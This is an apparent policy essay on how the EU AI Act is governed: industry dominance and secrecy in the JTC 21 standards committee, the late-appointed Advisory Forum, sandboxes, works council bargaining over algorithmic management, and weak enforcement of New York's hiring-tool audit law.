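CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for people who said they were involved and found 143.

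| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The count leaves out members who don't mention the committee online, so the real shares could differ. But in its written answers to the group, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry had the majority. It considered this natural for highly technical work, and added that civil society had clearly more experts here than in standards work for other safety laws.

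Large companies with offices in several countries also have an advantage that a head count does not capture, because they can join the standards body in each country. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Such agreement can look like the consensus that the working groups aim for.

The national standards bodies then vote on the result. At an event that CEN and CENELEC (2026) held in January, the union confederation ETUC explained why it has trouble influencing the national bodies. It does not have an expert for each of the 34 national members. It can give a formal opinion on a draft, but it rarely does, and it said this right has "limited teeth".

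Unions do have a role in the committee's work. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a union representative and a consumer representative jointly chair its task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that an ETUC task force met in June 2025 to prepare comments on two draft standards, including the quality management standard that the Commission cited this October. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether the comments changed anything, because the committee's minutes are not public.

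The secrecy also makes it hard to know whom to blame for a bad standard. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. The Parliament or a member state can object to a standard that the Commission has cited. But the Commission says the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. It had earlier told campaigners that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts came from.

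In April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* listed access to minutes and membership among the unresolved issues. The Ombudsman was still pressing the Commission for more openness in November. If a future standard let a ranking tool pass when it shortlisted women at 0.70 times the rate of men, a rejected applicant might never learn who had argued for allowing that.

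The process has also been slow, with the first standard arriving a year and a half after the original deadline. Seeking consensus is probably only part of the reason. The Commission made its request before the legislature had adopted the Act, and had to amend that request in 2025.

Even a fast and balanced committee should not decide everything. EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, states that standards must not regulate working conditions or interfere with collective bargaining. A standard could reasonably specify how to measure a scheduler's errors, but the retailer and its cashiers should decide how fast cashiers have to scan.

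### A forum that arrived late

The Advisory Forum has a better balance on paper. The Act requires its membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and smaller companies with larger ones. The Act lists industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia, but not unions, which presumably have to join as civil society. Registered non-profits hold about a fifth of the selected seats, roughly twice civil society's share in the standards committee, although the two categories are not identical.

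The Forum normally writes opinions only when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. But the Commission must consult the Forum when it requests new standards or drafts common specifications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). If the standards bodies failed to produce a usable bias test and the Commission wrote one itself, it would therefore have to consult the Forum. Advising on that test is probably the most useful thing the Forum could do for applicants, though the Commission could still ignore the advice.

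The Advisory Forum's main problem so far has been timing. Applications closed in September 2025, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency surrounding the establishment*, but the Commission didn't appoint the members until June 2026. The law centre ECNL points out that the Forum therefore missed important work on the high-risk guidelines and the Omnibus. In *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, EDRi complains that the Commission instead discussed the Omnibus in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry.

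The Forum first met on 19 June, a month after the Commission published its draft guidelines on which hiring tools are high-risk and four days before the original deadline for comments. The later extension gave members more time, but they still had to react to a finished draft.

### What sandboxes produce

A sandbox brings together far fewer people, usually one firm and its supervisors. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues give the example of a small company with a recruitment tool. The company proposes a way to test the tool, and the authority explains what it thinks the law requires. The company changes the tool or the test, and they repeat this until they agree on, for example, how much fairness or human oversight is enough. Their joint exit report can then help the next firm.

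A sandbox could work well for the CV ranker. The authority would see how scores vary between runs, and the firm would learn whether its test of 1,000 applicants was large enough. But the applicants are not represented. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) observes that sandboxes mainly help regulated companies manage their own risks, and that governments may choose projects to suit their industrial policy.

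The best-known evidence comes from *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, a study of the British financial regulator's sandbox by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues. It found that firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after they entered. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention, but the result does not show whether customers were better off.

Spain ran an early pilot sandbox for the AI Act with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 it published 16 guides to help other firms comply. The guides help small vendors, who can read them for free, but they are not binding. No sandbox seems to have published results showing that a hiring tool became fairer to applicants.

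More direct evidence comes from outside a sandbox. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, audited several makers of recruitment tools with their consent and published the results in 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. The regulator made nearly 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part.

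This apparent success for cooperation is weak evidence that cooperation works without enforcement, because the regulator could have opened investigations and imposed fines if the companies had refused to change. The companies' acceptance of the recommendations also doesn't show that they carried them out.

Honest tests in a sandbox can also incriminate the firm. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues suggest treating early results as lessons rather than grounds for penalties, so that firms will share them. This is sensible while the ranker runs in the background and affects nobody. Once the retailer uses it to reject people, the same protection would leave applicants to suffer from mistakes the firm is still learning to fix.

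### Agreements at the workplace

Workers have the most power in negotiation, at least in some countries. In Germany, an employer that wants a scheduler like the retailer's needs the works council's agreement, so it has an incentive to make a reasonable offer.

Virginia Doellgast and colleagues studied call centres in Germany and Norway for *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2023). Worker representatives there used their bargaining rights and data protection law to restrict how managers could use data on individual performance. A similar agreement at the retailer could let managers see a shop's overall scanning speed but not each cashier's. A product standard is unlikely to contain such a rule.

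Platform workers have negotiated too. In 2021, the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with Spain's two largest union confederations, CCOO and UGT. It gives workers' representatives information about the algorithms that organise the work and sets up a joint committee to discuss them.

Marguerita Lane and colleagues surveyed more than 5,300 workers and 2,000 firms in seven countries for the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023). Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more positive about AI's effects on their performance and working conditions. This may be partly because better employers are more likely to consult. The OECD's experiment on consultation in three German firms is better evidence of causation, but it was very small.

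The larger limitation is that many workers have no works council. In Germany, surveys by the Institute for Employment Research find councils in fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces, though these workplaces tend to be large and employ around two fifths of workers. Elsewhere, workers may have only a right to information or consultation. An article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions both, but Lewis and colleagues explain that the Court of Justice has refused to let workers rely on it directly, so it takes effect only through more specific EU or national laws.

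Applicants are worse off still. They don't elect the works council, and most of them will never work for the retailer. Their interests may even differ from those of current employees. A council might accept an intrusive tool for ranking applicants in return for a scheduler that is easier on employees. Negotiation is therefore a much better way to govern the scheduler than the ranking tool.

### Correcting the imbalance

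Ansell and Gash argued that collaboration needs a deliberate effort to correct unequal power by strengthening and representing important groups that lack the resources or organisation to take part properly.

By this test, the standards committee needs the most work. One full-time expert in each of its 34 member countries, at €80,000 a year each, would cost about €2.7 million a year. The EU could easily afford this, though it would be a large expense for a union confederation. Money alone would not be enough, because a company could also send more people. The committee could publish each expert's employer, require consultants to name the clients they represent, and count people from the same company as one voice when judging consensus.

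Industry would still have to take part. The people who build ranking tools know which tests are practical, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. The aim is to keep their expertise without letting one group decide what counts as fair.

Applicants are the hardest group to represent. They are looking for work, they rarely know one another, and few will spend three years discussing test methods. Public employment services could pay a varied group of jobseekers to examine draft tests for a few days and say what is missing. Equality bodies could then argue for those points throughout the drafting. This is less than full participation, but more realistic than expecting jobseekers to attend a plenary in Copenhagen.

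### Centralise the system or let it learn?

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, looked at the same bodies as Cancela-Outeda and worried more about overlap and unclear powers. They made three main proposals:

- Merge the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel, with subgroups to preserve specialist knowledge.
- Create a coordination hub where all the EU bodies concerned with AI can reach decisions together.
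- Clarify the AI Office's role, and perhaps turn it into an agency with its own legal identity and the power to make binding decisions.

The hub fits Cancela-Outeda's view well, at least if collaborative governance includes cooperation among public bodies. The merger is more doubtful. It would let experts on language models hear from unions and rights groups, but Novelli and colleagues themselves describe the Forum as close to institutionalised lobbying. Serving alongside lobbyists could make the independent experts' advice less credible, and the merged body would still only advise.

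The option of creating an agency with binding powers conflicts more clearly with the claim that collaboration is essential. If such an agency could apply the rules fairly by itself, collaboration would be useful but not essential. Novelli and colleagues see risks in this option too, since the agency could become isolated from other institutions or drift from the EU's wider goals.

They also note that the AI Board, unlike its counterpart in data protection, cannot settle disputes between national authorities. If one country restricts the ranker and another objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified, so this limit matters less than it seems. The bigger problem is that the Board cannot make an authority investigate if it does nothing.

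Researchers who study regulatory learning raise a different problem. Nobody yet knows what many of the Act's requirements mean in practice. Lewis and colleagues want a structured way for firms, authorities and affected people to share what they learn, using open data. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues go further and argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary, because it gives people room to work out what the rules should mean. They warn against fixing standards too early.

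They are right about numerical thresholds. If the standards bodies had adopted the four-fifths rule in 2023, vendors would now be optimising for a selection-rate ratio of 0.8, which the ranker in the worked bias test can reach without treating qualified women and men alike. But uncertainty is also harmful. While everyone learns how to apply the rules, a large vendor can afford lawyers but a small one may give up, and applicants who are treated unfairly in the meantime get no compensation.

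This approach is the most compatible with Cancela-Outeda's. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite Cancela-Outeda's article when they call the Act a distinctly collaborative framework. But learning, unlike Cancela-Outeda's approach, does not require shared decisions. An authority could learn a great deal by secretly testing 20 rankers and publishing the results. Lewis and colleagues count market surveillance, penalties and court appeals among the ways the system learns. They also note that affected people have little formal role in the Act beyond complaints, explanations and whistleblower protection, so the system may learn mostly from companies.

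### What happened in New York

New York City has tried imposing duties on hiring tools with little enforcement. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias within the year before use. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

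For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a jobseeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. If a recruiter considers a score alongside other criteria, for instance, the law covers the tool only if the score carries more weight than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, was exempt or used no such tool. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

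The city consulted the public before adopting these rules, holding hearings and revising its draft, but the resulting definition is easy to avoid and hard to check.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city department responsible for enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. The auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls about these tools did not reach the right place. They also reviewed 32 companies that the department had already reviewed, and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance where the department had found one.

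The second comparison is more telling because the auditors found the 17 cases, though only potential breaches, at companies the department had already checked. The department needed to check more thoroughly, and to do so without waiting for complaints from people who didn't know a tool had ranked them. More discussion with vendors would not have fixed that problem.

The lesson carries over to the EU only in part, because the AI Act closes some of New York's gaps:

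| | New York City | EU, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | On the employer | On the vendor and the employer |
| Tool that scores applicants, with a person deciding | Often outside the law | High-risk in almost every case |
| Who tests for bias | An independent auditor | The vendor |
| Public record | Summary on the employer's website | Entry in an EU database, with group results where appropriate |
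| Maximum fine for the retailer | $1,500 per violation | €18 million for most breaches |

An EU vendor will therefore find it harder to claim that its ranker is out of scope, and it risks a much larger penalty. But the EU rules are weaker on independence, since New York requires an outside auditor. Both systems also depend on an authority that actively looks for problems. Several member states still lack a working authority, and an €18 million fine will not deter much if nobody is ready to impose it.

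New York never tried a standing forum of vendors, unions and equality bodies, so its experience is also not a fair test of collaboration. But it shows that a clear duty to test and publish can fail for lack of enforcement, even when the method is simple and widely known. The EU's rules could fail for the same reason even if it solves its problem with standards.

### What to negotiate and what to impose

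Collaboration suits tasks where knowledge is spread across different groups and mistakes are easy to correct, such as building a shared set of test CVs. Vendors know the file formats, recruiters know what a good shop manager's CV looks like, and equality bodies know which groups a careless test would leave out. If they forget foreign diplomas, they can add them in the next version. The same goes for methods of measuring bias, guidance on how recruiters should check a ranking, and model wording for notices to applicants. Limits on monitoring also suit negotiation, but at the workplace, with the people they will affect.

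Collaboration works poorly when one side gains by refusing to agree. A vendor will not voluntarily withdraw its best-selling ranking tool, and it has an incentive to keep discussing whether a ratio of 0.70 is a problem. An authority can listen to the vendor first, but it should not need the vendor's consent to act.

Deciding how much inequality is acceptable falls between the two. Experts can calculate that a ranker shortlists 60% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women, but they can't calculate whether the law should allow that gap. Outsiders should have a say, but the legislature, the Commission or a court should decide, because people can find out what these bodies decided and challenge it, which they can't do with a private committee whose membership is secret.

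The two approaches work best together. German employers negotiate seriously with works councils partly because a conciliation board will decide for them if they can't reach agreement. The Commission could create similar pressure by giving the standards bodies a firm deadline for agreeing on a bias test for hiring tools, and starting work on its own version in the meantime. It can already do this under its power to write common specifications, provided the Act's conditions are met. Vendors that preferred a standard they had helped to write would then have a reason to finish it.
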